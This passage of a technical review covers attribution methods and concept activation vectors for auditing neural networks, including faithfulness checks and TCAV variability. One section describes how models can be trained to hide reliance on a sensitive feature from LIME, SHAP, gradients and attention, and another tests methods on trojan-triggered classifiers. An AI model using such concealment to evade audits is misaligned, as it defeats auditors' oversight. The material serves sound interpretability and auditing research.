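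A result from one generated text may not hold for others. Admoni and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write five explanations of each answer and compared each explanation's attribution scores with the answer's. With LIME, the average rank correlation was 0.05 for the worst of the five explanations and 0.32 for the best. LIME's random sampling could explain part of this gap, but Integrated Gradients, which uses no random sampling, also produced a gap, with averages of 0.34 for the worst and 0.49 for the best.

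Some studies therefore compute attributions for several texts per prompt. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a study of whether written reasoning affects the answer, generates eight reasoning traces per question for most of its models and computes attributions for up to four of the traces. However, it keeps only traces in which the reasoning improved on answering without it, so the results don't represent everything the models write. An auditor who has collected letters for two names could compute attributions for a random selection from each group. Choosing the most striking letters would show what influenced those letters but not what usually influences the model's letters.

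### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can obscure the prompt's influence. When Qwen3-8B answered a question directly, 26 percent of the prompt tokens containing the evidence were among the top-scoring tenth. When it reasoned first, 9 percent were. The comparison used a single example, but it fits the drift towards generated text that other researchers have measured.

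CAGE needs a map for every generated token, which takes too long for such traces. Pan and colleagues' method, FlashTrace, scores a whole span of tokens at once. It first scores how much each earlier token contributed to the answer. It then treats the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by those scores, and computes how much the prompt contributed to them. In the example with Emily, this one extra step gives the same totals as CAGE, 0.73 and 0.27. With longer reasoning, FlashTrace needs more steps to cover longer paths.

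FlashTrace is much faster because attention heads compute weighted sums, so it can add up the weights for the whole target span first and process each source vector only once. For 5,000 generated tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while Information Flow Routes, an earlier method that traces contributions through a network's layers, took more than 38 minutes.

The extra steps did little to improve faithfulness. Pan and colleagues write that one step "significantly improves faithfulness", but in their results for MoreHopQA, RISE was 0.127 without it and 0.128 with it, and MAS improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. They also tested an exhaustive version of Information Flow Routes that follows influence through every reasoning token, much as CAGE does. This version did better than FlashTrace, so tracing may help when it doesn't merge the tokens into one span.

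| Method on MoreHopQA (Qwen3-8B) | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Information Flow Routes | 0.146 | 0.228 |
| FlashTrace, no extra step | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, one extra step | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, three extra steps | 0.133 | 0.209 |
| Exhaustive tracing | 0.116 | 0.193 |
| DeltaTrace | 0.070 | 0.155 |

The method in *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the best result in the table, and it doesn't use a token graph. It explains the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with end-of-sequence markers in place of the tokens under study, scoring the same response both times. It then divides the difference in log-probability among the replaced tokens.

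DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs instead of the gradient at the original input. For a product, it multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other. If the product changes from 1 × 2 to 3 × 4, the factors receive 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 2 = 4, which add up to the actual change of 10. The gradient at 3 × 4 would give 8 and 6, a total of 14. DeltaTrace's scores therefore add up to the measured difference, and negative scores mark tokens that made the response less likely.

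On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The exceptions were the three tasks that required the model to look up several items in a long text. Liang and colleagues also compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace on Qwen3.5-9B, where DeltaTrace had the lower RISE on 9 of the 13 tasks. These results show that a method can keep negative scores and still do well over a long response. But DeltaTrace and FlashTrace differ in much more than their treatment of signs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the negative scores contribute.

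The test also favours DeltaTrace. It replaces prompt tokens with the same end-of-sequence marker that DeltaTrace uses, and it measures the probability of the complete response, which is what DeltaTrace explains. Pan and colleagues computed the Information Flow Routes map for the answer tokens only, so the test scored that map on text it was not meant to explain.

More importantly, this test can't show whether a method has traced the answer correctly. Removing a prompt word that shaped the reasoning lowers the probability of the whole response, even if that part of the reasoning had no effect on the answer. A direct test would be to change the prompt word, have the model write new reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

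A case for following every path comes from models that read pictures as well as text. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, describe a response whose reasoning mentions an officer's badge. The part of the picture that shows the officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd when they added up all paths. Their method, VTRACE, uses nearly the same formula as CAGE:

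$$R = (I - \gamma \widehat{W})^{-1} - I$$

Here $\widehat{W}$ contains the direct scores divided by the largest one, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of longer paths. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 and replacing $\widehat{W}$ with CAGE's normalised matrix gives exactly CAGE's $Y$.

On MMStar, one of six visual reasoning benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues found that VTRACE had a RISE of 0.352 when they removed only image patches, compared with 0.384 for the next best method, AttnLRP. VTRACE also computes its direct scores differently from AttnLRP, so the extra paths may explain only part of this gain. Like CAGE, VTRACE is limited because it discards negative scores and keeps the response fixed.

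Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, produces a table like the one in CAGE's first step but keeps the signs and doesn't add up paths. It removes sentences or reasoning steps from a fixed text, re-scores each later step, and fits a linear model to the changes in log-probability. By default it removes one step at a time, so the result is the leave-one-out score if there is no penalty on the weights.

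They compared AttriCoT with Thought Anchors, which masks a sentence and measures how the next-token distributions change in later sentences. On school maths problems, removing the steps AttriCoT ranked highest reduced the log-probability of later steps by 3 to 19 percent more than removing those ranked highest by the better version of Thought Anchors. The lead is modest, and the test measures the same quantity AttriCoT is fitted to.

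The tables also show how reliance on the prompt changes during reasoning. Wei and colleagues found that the prompt's relative importance generally starts high, falls as the model builds on its own steps, then rises again to a peak between about 50 and 80 percent of the way through the output. They suspect that the model returns to the question at this point to check its answer, and they plan to test this.

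## Checking whether the scores reflect the model

Attribution methods often disagree about the same text, and there are no known correct scores to compare them against. Researchers therefore check for properties that faithful scores should have. It makes sense to start with the weakest property, that the scores depend on the model at all.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. In the second, they compared the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a network trained to memorise shuffled labels. The second network got more than 95 percent of the training pictures right but could only guess on new ones.

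Plain gradients and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero at each step back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and ranking the pixels by the absolute value of their scores gave a similar order. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Multiplying by the input can produce both effects. Suppose a linear function has inputs of 10 and 0.1. Weights of 0.5 and −1 give scores of 5 and −0.1, while weights of −1 and 0.8 give −10 and 0.08. The first score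 has the larger absolute value both times because its input is much larger, but the signs depend on the weights.

This problem largely disappears for text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the weight test on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. The Integrated Gradients scores lost nearly all similarity to the originals once the top layer's weights were randomized. This is probably because each token's score is a sum over its embedding, in which positive and negative terms cancel, and because embeddings have no visible structure like the outline of a bird. The similarity measures are averages over only ten texts.

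*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions whether failing the test shows that a method is flawed. Yona and Greenfeld point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it. They built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the random one.

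Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove much either. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise gets an excellent result, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. The paper also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation test, but much better on a test that blurred the highlighted parts of the picture.

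Sometimes a faithful map should barely change when a layer is randomised. Many image networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so similar maps were appropriate. A transformer's residual stream works in the same way, so randomising one layer leaves intact what earlier layers added to the stream.

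*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two fixes for the original test. One reduces the effect of noise by averaging over samples. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes when the whole network is randomized, instead of comparing maps. Binder and colleagues would use the original test only to check whether the weights affect the map, not to rank methods that pass. This is safer because a method that outputs random numbers also passes.

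### Removing the highlighted text

The next check is whether the tokens with the highest scores matter to the output. Let $r$ be those tokens, $x \setminus r$ the rest of the text, and $f$ the probability of the original output. Two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important tokens should weaken the prediction. Those tokens alone should nearly reproduce the original prediction, so sufficiency should be close to zero.

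Suppose a classifier gives "The film was not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative. If a method selects "not good", the classifier might give the remaining words 0.50 and the selected words alone 0.88. Comprehensiveness is then 0.40 and sufficiency 0.02. If the method selects only "good", the classifier might give the remaining words 0.70 and "good" alone 0.05. Comprehensiveness is then 0.20 and sufficiency 0.85.

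Both measures depend on how many tokens the analyst selects. Deletion and insertion avoid this choice by removing or restoring tokens in $K$ steps, in order of their scores, and averaging the results:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_{-k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_{+k})$$

Here $x_{-k}$ is the text after $k$ steps of removal, and $x_{+k}$ contains only the tokens restored in the first $k$ steps. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. If three removals reduce the probability to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the deletion score is their average, 0.3. A worse order that gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 scores 0.53. The tests of CAGE and DeltaTrace use RISE, a deletion score of this kind. Such tests check the order of the tokens but not the size of their scores, which is why OLMoE's rankings could do well despite large completeness errors.

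All four measures share leave-one-out's problem with broken sentences, which gets worse as more words are removed. Comparing a method with a random order only partly helps, because removing some words does more grammatical damage than removing others. A method that ranks "not" and "was" highly may do well for that reason alone. Binder and colleagues note that the measurements depend on how the input is altered, but they still prefer these tests to randomisation because the tests are run on the trained model itself.

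A good deletion score also doesn't show that a word is related to the correct answer. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, deletion tests and many attribution methods assign importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one input is a signal plus noise, a second is the same noise, and the model subtracts the second from the first. Removing the second input changes the output, although that input by itself contains no information about the signal. Assigning it importance is correct if the goal is to identify what the model uses, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the input predicts the outcome.

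### Scores that reward keeping more text

Zhao and Shan tried to make these tests gentler with Soft-NS and Soft-NC, the soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Instead of cutting the text at a threshold, they treat each token's score $s_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, as a probability. For Soft-NS, each token's embedding survives with probability $s_i$ and otherwise becomes a vector of zeros. For Soft-NC, it survives with probability $1 - s_i$. The measures are

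$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Each $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after a change to the input: $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ when high-scoring tokens tend to be kept, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ when they tend to be removed, and $\Delta_0$ when every embedding is set to zero. Higher is better for both metrics.

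A method can do well on both measures just by giving high scores, even if the scores don't show which tokens matter. If every token scores 0.8, for example, the Soft-NS test keeps 80 percent of the text, so the output changes little, and the Soft-NC test removes 80 percent, so the output changes a lot.

Huang and Chan (2026) found this effect in practice in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while most gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores had the second-highest Soft-NS of the eight methods tested (0.132, compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients). This finding weakens two earlier results, ReAGent's 17 wins in 18 comparisons and HETA's largest lead, because both came from these measures.

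Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. With a target of 0.6, $\alpha$ is ½ and the scores become 0.9 and 0.3. The order of the tokens stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected amount of text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

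They also introduce an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. At each layer, it scores token $i$ by

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\Big)$$

where $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the vector that attention can copy from the token, $w_c$ is the gradient of the target logit with respect to that entry of the attention output, and $\lambda_i$ measures how well the token matches what the attention head is looking for. The scores from several layers then go into one map. This takes about a third of a second per review, compared with 17.5 seconds for ReAGent. Like CAGE, Grad-ELLM discards negative effects, so it cannot show that a name made a good outcome less likely.

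On Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, the average results over five datasets were as follows.

| Method | Controlled Soft-NS | Controlled Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value Zeroing (blanks out one token's representation at a time) | 0.593 | 0.378 |
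| DeepLIFT (compares activations with those for a baseline) | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Grad-ELLM also had the best average Soft-NC on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but came seventh of nine on Soft-NS on both. Its Soft-NC lead was only 0.003 on one of the two models, and on the other it came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would have come fourth there. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they reported, while most competing methods ran with default settings. ReAGent did poorly, but Huang and Chan had limited it to 32 steps to save time, far fewer than it took in Zhao and Shan's tests.

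A more serious concern is that the random scores beat three methods on Soft-NC in the table, and all eight on one set of film reviews with a smaller model. Huang and Chan report that attribution methods do better than random scores only when the target is above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. The correction removes an unfair advantage, but its rankings are too unstable to use for choosing a method for an audit.

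### Methods with favourite words and positions

A method may also tend to highlight certain positions or words regardless of the text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for this by training classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One set used only full stops and commas, another only "table", "the" and full stops, and a third used punctuation marks with no repeats. There was nothing to learn, so without a position bias, the top-scoring token should fall equally often in each position over many sequences.

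The attribution scores were often spread unevenly. Measured as distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, the plain gradient scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, a newer model, on the sequences of full stops and commas. With ModernBERT, it gave much higher scores to the start of the sequence. Integrated Gradients scored 0.11 with BERT and 0.16 with ModernBERT. In general, attribution scores depended less on position with ModernBERT than with BERT, but more on the particular token.

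Kamp and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect statements about causes, this time scoring above 0.98 on an accuracy measure. They joined three causal sentences and presented them in all six orders, so each sentence appeared equally often in each position. If one sentence has the strongest evidence, the methods should highlight it wherever it appears, and therefore highlight each position equally often. With BERT, they slightly favoured the last position.

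Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal the problem on the artificial data. Both were close to zero for nearly every method, because the classifiers' probabilities hardly changed no matter what Kamp and colleagues removed.

They conclude that the preferences come from the attribution methods, since the methods differ on the same model. This is less certain for the plain gradient. A classifier trained on random labels may still be slightly more sensitive to its first token, and the gradient would then correctly describe the effect of very small changes. Either way, the risk for an auditor is that a name might score higher at the start of a prompt than at the end, so it helps to move the name and compute the scores again.

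### What complete and linear scores cannot tell

Even a method that does well in these tests may not answer an auditor's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers questions about how a model's output changes when one feature moves a certain distance from its current value, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan.

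The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously within a range around its current value, and that at least some of the baseline lies outside that range. Finally, it assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way within the range while varying freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually flexible enough.

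Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input. For example, a single feature might have a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. The function $f(x) = x$ rises from 0 to 1 over this range. Another function rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls with slope −1, so it also reaches 1 at $x = 1$. By completeness, the feature gets a score of 1 in both cases, but increasing it slightly from 1 raises the first function's output and lowers the second's.

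Now suppose an analyst uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a model whose output falls, and specificity the probability of recognising one whose output rises, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on these scores can guarantee a better combination.

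This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images. They moved individual features by up to 10 percent of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to random.

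Several uses of attribution are compatible with the theorem. Plain gradients correctly detect sensitivity to small enough changes, and most methods give correct results for linear models. The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out, which lacks completeness. It also doesn't rule out using Integrated Gradients for questions about the baseline itself, such as when the baseline is the same prompt with the other name.

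Bilodeau and colleagues' proof assumes continuous inputs, though they expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values. Either way, their advice applies to text. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the changed inputs, which for a group cue means using the swap test.

### Models trained to hide what they use

The checks so far assume that nobody has tried to deceive the auditor. In 2020, three groups showed that developers can build models that rely on a sensitive feature while the explanations highlight other features.

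Slack and colleagues built a system that hides its use of race from LIME and SHAP, which both rely on altered copies of an input. The system first predicts whether an input is real or an altered copy. It then bases its decisions on race for real people and on an irrelevant feature for altered copies. LIME and SHAP fit their scores mostly to the altered copies, so they tend to attribute the decisions to the irrelevant feature. In text, copies with random words missing would be easy to recognise. A test that swaps one name for another, such as Emily for Greg, would be harder to fool because the changed prompt looks like any other.

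Dimanov and colleagues trained an existing model further, with a penalty on the gradient with respect to a sensitive feature. The feature's importance dropped under several explanation methods, while the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. This can happen if, for example, gender is coded as 0 or 1 and the model's output is flat near both values but rises steeply around 0.5. The gradient with respect to gender is then zero for every real person, but changing gender from 0 to 1 still changes the output by the full height of the step.

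Pruthi and colleagues trained models to identify a person's gender from a short biography, while penalising attention to words such as "he" and "she". The attention weights on those words became tiny, but the models remained far more accurate than models that weren't given them. Some had learned to pass the information through neighbouring words.

These experiments prove that hiding is possible, but not that ordinary training causes it. They matter most when a company supplies the explanations for its own model, because a clean heat map is then weak evidence. An outside auditor should be able to run the model on inputs they choose.

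### Whether the scores help people

An explanation might pass every check and still be useless. In 2023, Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods from Captum on image classifiers with trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen answer. They compared each map with the trigger's location. Most methods usually matched it better than an edge detector did, but only occlusion, the 2013 method that covers parts of the picture, consistently did better than a blank map.

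A map can score worse than a blank one and still clearly show where the trigger is, because the test adds up the errors over all pixels. If a trigger covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, a blank map has an error of 100. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel 0.02 has an error of 198. Still, a map that marked a single trigger pixel and nothing else would have scored better than the blank one, with an error of 99.

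A more basic objection is that attribution describes only the inputs an analyst already has. The analyst might learn as much by reading many of the model's outputs and looking for patterns, and few if any studies have compared the two approaches. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict how a network will respond to particular inputs. In these tests, some methods usually failed and others succeeded only occasionally.

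In the best counterexample, which involves text, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) looked for mistakes in a classifier that detects whether a story describes someone getting hurt. People rewrote passages until the classifier missed an injury, using token scores to choose which words to change. This uncovered real errors that nobody had known about. But the method took a lot of human work and found only errors close to an existing passage, so Ziegler and colleagues thought it would be hard to scale.

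The scores didn't need to be very faithful for this. Each one was a suggestion, and running the classifier on the new passage showed whether it was right, so a bad suggestion took only a few minutes to rule out. An auditor can use a heat map of a reference letter in the same way, by changing the highlighted words and having the model write again. But the map can fail to highlight the applicant's name even when the name affects the letter, so the auditor should swap the name whatever its score.

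## Building and testing a concept activation vector

Attribution methods score pixels or tokens, whereas a concept activation vector lets an auditor test for an idea that no single pixel or token contains, such as stripes or femininity. The result depends on the layer, the examples that define the concept, and the random examples used for comparison.

### From examples to a score

In Kim and colleagues' method, the analyst collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records its activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface, and the CAV is the unit vector perpendicular to this surface, pointing to the concept's side.

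The next step needs pictures of the class under study, such as zebras. Let $f_l(x)$ be the activation of picture $x$ at layer $l$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network that turns this activation into the logit for class $k$. The picture's sensitivity to concept $C$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

where $v_C^l$ is the CAV. It measures how fast the logit rises as the activation moves along the CAV. If a layer had only two numbers, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

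The TCAV score then follows from a simple count:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{n_+}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures of the class, and $n_+$ is the number of those with a positive sensitivity.

The TCAV score is the share of pictures with a positive sensitivity, whatever its size. Suppose five zebra pictures have sensitivities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.05, −0.2 and −0.9. Three of the five are positive, so the score is 0.6, which suggests that stripes favour the class. But the mean sensitivity is −0.11, which suggests the opposite. Kim and colleagues chose the score because it is easy to interpret, and they point out that another measure could take the sizes into account. Even a score of 1 doesn't prove a strong effect, because a tiny positive sensitivity in every picture also gives 1.

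Some layers are unsuitable for this test. If the network has no non-linear function after the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every picture. The sensitivity is also the same, so the score for a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) leaves such layers out for this reason.

A classifier will produce a CAV from any two sets of pictures, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, halving the significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the scores with those of CAVs that separate one random set from another. This is safer because the average score for random CAVs is often close to 0.5 but doesn't have to be.

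With enough runs, even a negligible effect can pass the significance test. If the scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, 500 runs would give a standard error of 0.0045, and the result would be highly significant. The runs also reuse the same concept pictures, so they can't show whether other pictures of stripes would have led to a different result.

### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues tested two widely used networks that classify photographs, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As they expected, the concept "striped" was important for zebras, "red" for fire engines and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. "Arms" mattered more than other concepts for dumbbells, which fits an earlier finding that a picture generated to activate a network's dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the dumbbell. They also found that the class "ping-pong ball" was linked to people of a particular race.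 This link was stronger in layers near the output, while stripes influenced the zebra class in earlier layers.

At one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" always had the highest score.

These results mostly agree with common sense, so they are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. The experiment with captioned pictures is a stronger test, because each network's accuracy without captions shows what it relied on. The four networks were trained on pictures with different shares of wrong captions. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture and had high TCAV scores for it. For cucumbers, the networks' accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. The TCAV scores matched the accuracy results well, although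 the experiment covered only a few networks and classes.

In the medical experiment, a model graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. At level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also had a high score, which may partly explain why the model often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who advised on the study said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. Kim and colleagues did not change the model to test whether this would help.

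### Scores that change from run to run

A new random set changes the CAV slightly and sometimes changes the conclusion. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst could get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Their example is the concept "female" in a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The analyst could infer from the first score that the concept pushes the prediction in a consistent direction, and from the second that it doesn't.

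More random examples make the CAV itself more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that its variance falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. This held approximately in their experiments with models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The text models were a BERT sentiment classifier and SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

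The TCAV score often fails to stabilize in the same way. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is zero. The estimate might be 0.01 or −0.01 with few random examples and 0.0001 or −0.0001 with many, but in both cases the picture counts as positive about half the time. Because all the pictures share one CAV, the estimates for several of these borderline pictures can change sign together, which changes the score for the whole class. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score barely fell as *N* grew.

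They recommend splitting the random examples into several smaller sets, training a CAV on each and averaging the scores. The variance of the average over *s* independent runs falls in proportion to 1/*s*. For uses that need the vector itself, such as steering, they recommend training a single CAV on as many examples as possible.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue against splitting the examples, because smaller sets produce noisier CAVs and pull the average score towards 0.5. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is positive and twice the standard error of an estimate based on all the examples. If the errors are normally distributed, a single CAV built from all of them gets the sign right 97.7 percent of the time. Splitting the examples into four sets doubles the standard error, so each CAV is right only 84.1 percent of the time. Averaging the four results gives a more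 stable score but understates how clear the evidence is.

Their alternative trains one CAV on all the examples and replaces each yes-or-no vote with a probability:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the estimated sensitivity of the $i$-th of $m$ pictures, $\tau_i$ is the standard error of that estimate, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the analyst has no prior expectation about the concept's effect, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With a standard error of 0.1, the five zebra pictures contribute 1.00, 0.84, 0.69, 0.02 and 0.00, and the score drops from 0.6 to 0.51.

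This version accounts for how certain each sign is, but still not for how large the effect is. A sensitivity of −0.9 lowers the score only slightly more than one of −0.2, so the score stays above 0.5 even though the mean sensitivity is negative. An auditor who cares about effect size should also report the mean.

Schnoor and colleagues also prove that a flatter version of their curve has the same expected score as the average over several runs, with no more variance. The proof assumes that CAVs are normally distributed and that the analyst knows their covariance. In practice, the analyst has to estimate it, which averaging doesn't require. If the estimate is good, a single CAV makes better use of a limited number of examples than averaging does.

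Researchers also disagree about where the variation comes from. *E-TCAV* (2026), which introduces a faster way to approximate TCAV scores, attributes it to the choice of linear classifier. Wenkmann and Garreau tried several ways of computing the concept direction and found broadly the same pattern with each, so a different classifier is unlikely to solve the problem of borderline pictures.

### When the classifier's vector misses the concept

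Even a stable vector can point in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) argues that this happens because the classifier is trained to separate the two sets of examples, not to estimate what the concept adds to the activations.

In a layer with two neurons, the first might respond to both stripes and brightness, and the second only to brightness. A classifier detects stripes best by subtracting the second activation from the first, so its vector points along (1, −1). But adding stripes to a picture changes only the first activation, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). If a class's logit is the first activation plus twice the second, its derivative is 1 along (1, 0) and 1 − 2 = −1 along (1, −1). Adding stripes raises the logit, so the correct TCAV score is 1, but the classifier's vector gives a score of 0. The second neuron is a suppressor variable,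 like the noise input that misleads readers of attribution scores.

Pahde and colleagues' remedy, the pattern-based CAV, reverses the regression. It predicts the activations from the concept label $t$ instead of predicting the label from the activations $a$:

$$v^{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a, t]}{\sigma_t^2}$$

A concept activation vector can be computed as the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without. In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate might represent stripes and the second brightness. If the striped and unstriped pictures are equally bright on average, brightness cancels out and the vector points along (1, 0).

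Pahde and colleagues compared both kinds of CAV with a reference direction, the difference in activations between pictures with and without the concept. The pattern-based CAV was closer to this reference in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on three datasets. The comparison favours the pattern-based CAV because it is itself a difference between average activations. Still, the reference is appropriate for finding out what would happen if someone added stripes to a picture.

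They also tested TCAV scores on artificial pictures of birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as a wing or a beak, and the other parts were random, so the networks had to rely on the defining part. The scores should therefore have been far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks, while classifier-based CAVs did so on only one. However, distance from 0.5 ignores the direction of the effect, so a score of 0 counts as perfect even though the defining part should raise the logit. In some example pictures, the pattern-based CAV did get the direction right on a VGG16 network, giving wings a positive sensitivity, while the classifier-based CAV wrongly gave them a negative one.

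It is less clear how often the choice matters in practice. *FastCAV* (2025) describes a method that is up to 63.6 times faster than training a classifier and reports that it produces similar vectors. The method subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples, which gives the same direction as a pattern-based CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that different methods gave very similar vectors. These results can be consistent with those of Pahde and colleagues, because the classifier-based and pattern-based directions coincide when the activations vary about equally in every direction for reasons unrelated to the concept. An analyst can compute both and check the angle between them.

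The classifier's vector may still be the better choice for deciding whether a picture contains a concept, since the classifier was trained to do that. A pattern-based CAV also does not correct for unbalanced examples. If the striped pictures are brighter on average, the difference between the averages includes brightness.

### Concepts mixed with other concepts

A CAV represents whatever distinguishes the concept examples from the comparison examples, which may include more than the named concept. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties.

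Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also separates examples of a second concept from other pictures. They studied this with Elements, a dataset they created of artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, in which they could control how often concepts occurred together. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When the two always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as separately trained CAVs for the same concept. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions, so a CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

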